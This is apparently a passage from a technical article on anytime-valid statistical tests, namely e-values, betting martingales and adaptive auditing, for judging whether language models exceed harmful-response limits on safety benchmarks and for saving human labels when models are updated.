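Suppose the other nine benchmarks each have an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way. The average is then (189 + 9)/10 = 19.8, just short of the 20 needed to reject the global null at the 5% level. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the exact p-value of 0.00057 by ten, giving 0.0057, which is easily small enough to reject. Both methods make roughly a tenfold correction, but the e-value was weaker evidence to start with. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, and Vovk and Wang prove that no other conversion gives a smaller one, so 189 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0053, about nine times the exact one.

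The average of e-values needs no multiplier because dependence doesn't change the expected value of an average, a fact also used in the proof for twice the average p-value. Vovk and Wang prove that, under arbitrary dependence, no other symmetric rule for merging e-values can give a result above 1 that is larger than the average.

Independent e-values can also be multiplied, since the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. If the e-values are dependent, their product may not be an e-value. Suppose an e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise 0, and a second benchmark is a copy of the first. The product is 400 with probability 1/20 and otherwise 0, so its expected value is 20 instead of 1.

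Multiplying e-values is powerful when a failure is widespread. If all ten benchmarks had 28 harmful responses in 400, each e-value would be 3.4. The average would also be 3.4, but the product would be about 205,000. Multiplication works poorly when only one benchmark shows a failure. Suppose that benchmark has an e-value of 189 and the other nine each have 20 harmful responses, exactly at the limit, which gives each an e-value of 0.06. The product would be about two billionths, while the average would be 18.9. When benchmarks overlap only within separate groups, an evaluator can average the e-values within each group and multiply the averages.

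### Stopping early and choosing the next prompt

The evaluator can update the likelihood ratio after every response and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The ratio can be read as the wealth of a gambler who started with one unit and bets on each response. If the model meets its limit, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth is at most 1 under any stopping rule, including "stop on reaching 20". By Markov's inequality, the wealth therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, even if the test never ends. This result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call tests with this property anytime-valid.

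Ordinary p-values don't stay valid under repeated checking. If an evaluator recalculated one after every prompt and stopped once it fell to 0.05, she would eventually reject every model that is exactly at its limit. Bayesian stopping rules offer a different kind of protection. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies them to language models, warns that choosing items adaptively may undermine the validity of the decision to stop.

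With the 8% alternative, the wealth takes 230 to 265 prompts on average to reach 20 if the model's true rate is 9%, and about 1,000 or more if it is 7%. Below about 6.4%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test may never detect the breach.

The evaluator can also use earlier results to choose the next prompt. Under the null hypothesis, each bet must still be fair or unfavourable given everything she has seen. A model can meet a 5% limit on average but exceed it on requests about fraud, and an evaluator who noticed this could ask only about fraud. The null hypothesis therefore has to be that the model meets the limit in every category she may choose from, not just on average. She can't use prompts whose answers she already knows, and the method doesn't correct for a developer having tuned the model on the test set.

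*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to test whether a model has changed since its last evaluation. Both versions answer each prompt, and a small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, bets on how their toxicity scores differ. If nothing has changed, each score is equally likely to be higher, so the network can't profit on average.

### Auditing for the worst subgroup

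*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for auditors who search for failures and decide where to look as they go. The null hypothesis is that the system's average score is at least q on every subgroup that makes up at least a fixed share of all queries. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup on which they suspect the system does poorly, draws a query from it, and bets that the answer will be wrong.

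Severe failures take few observations to detect. With a threshold of 85% correct and an alternative of 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.7, and each right one by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. A subgroup with a true accuracy of 60% takes about 16 to 22 queries to detect on average. But auditors rarely start in the right place, and bets lost during the search would reduce the wealth. The most powerful version in the paper therefore estimates the failure rate from past answers and divides the initial stake among bets that start at different times.

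A second test determines whether the system has passed. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failing subgroup by the m-th observation and will stay with failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system passed this particular audit. The researchers prove that no anytime-valid test can have power above its false-alarm rate before observation m, so the auditor has to wait until then. Passing shows that the system is sound on every subgroup only in the limit of large m, and only if the strategy is certain to find a failing subgroup eventually when one exists.

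The researchers simulated a system with a weakness in chemistry on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. In the most severe case, its chemistry accuracy was 25–40%, against a threshold of 85%. An auditor who knew where the failure was could reject after as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who learned from earlier answers needed more questions, but found failures far more often than those who sampled by a fixed plan. Auditors using fixed plans frequently passed systems with a real failure, the error a safety evaluator most needs to avoid.

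The second experiment used human annotations of 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. A language model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the categories with lower agreement more often (rank correlation −0.84 with accuracy). Neither experiment used a safety benchmark, and both used an automated auditor in place of the human experts who usually do this work.

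### Saving labels when a model changes

Human labels are often the main expense, so several 2026 papers use anytime-valid tests to buy fewer of them. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, decide whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or left it within a tolerance. Their method, SOLD, has a judge model predict the change on every prompt, then asks for human labels one at a time. Each label gives an estimate of the average change:

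Z = average prediction + (label − prediction)/r

where r is the probability of choosing that prompt relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r corrects for the uneven sampling, so the judge's errors don't bias the estimate. Four tests share the labels and bet on Z, and each rejects when its wealth reaches 2/α. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of at most two true null hypotheses, which keeps its probability at or below α.

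Labelling mostly the prompts the judge is unsure about can backfire. When the judge is almost certain about a prompt, r is tiny, so a surprising label would make Z very large. The bets have to stay small enough to withstand such a label, even if one never appears. SOLD avoids this by labelling each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

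The researchers replayed four updates of open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Uniform sampling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD, and the rule that favours uncertain prompts needed 9.5 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 runs. The benefit of choosing prompts cleverly varies, however. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules.

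Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, labels only the items that the old and new models answer differently, since identical answers can't change the accuracy. Across 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels because the models disagreed so rarely. The theory excludes open-ended responses scored by a judge, so it doesn't cover most safety benchmarks.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's score and stops when the interval around it is narrow enough. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, also stops early but uses the same data to divide up the questions and to calculate the interval. In a simulation, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. On MMLU, a large knowledge test, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 labels from a pool of 115,700, while a standard e-value method needed 8,144. Both methods are anytime-valid, so this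 comparison doesn't show that e-values need fewer labels than a test with a fixed sample size.

Reaching a separate anytime-valid verdict on every benchmark takes many evaluations. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares this approach with a single test of a weighted average fixed in advance. When J benchmarks have equal weights, costs and variances, an interval for the average built from separate benchmark intervals is at least √J times as wide as one built directly. With ten benchmarks, the evaluator would need at least ten times as many evaluations for the same precision.

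### Do e-values cost too much power?

The usual objection to e-values is that they have less power than p-values. On the 400-prompt benchmark, the exact test for a breach rejects at 28 harmful responses. The likelihood ratio at the end of the run reaches 20 only at 32, and no other alternative lowers that number. This loss of power comes from protecting against early stopping, and the evaluator incurs it even if she runs all 400 prompts.

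If she stops early, she recovers some of the lost power. For a model with a true rate of 9%, the 8% likelihood ratio reaches 20 at some point within 400 prompts in roughly 85% of runs, compared with 93% for the exact test, but the likelihood ratio needs only about 220 prompts on average. For a model with a true rate of 7%, the loss is larger, because the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in roughly 35% of runs while the exact test detects the model in just over half.

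The comparison also changes when the evaluator combines benchmarks with unknown dependence, because p-value methods then lose power too. If one benchmark out of ten fails and the others sit at the limit, the average e-value needs 37 harmful responses to reject, Bonferroni's rule needs 33, and twice the average p-value never rejects. If all ten fail equally, the average e-value needs 32, Bonferroni's rule 33, and twice the average p-value 30. The average e-value is not the best in either case, but it detects both kinds of failure. When the experiments are independent, e-values can even outperform p-values, as a simple e-value method did against standard p-value methods in Vovk and Wang's simulations.

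Given these numbers, exact p-values are the better choice for a fixed suite that an automated judge has already scored, with resampling if the question is whether the model got worse. E-values are worth using, despite their drawbacks, when experts must label each response by hand or when a red team chooses each attack after seeing how the last one went.
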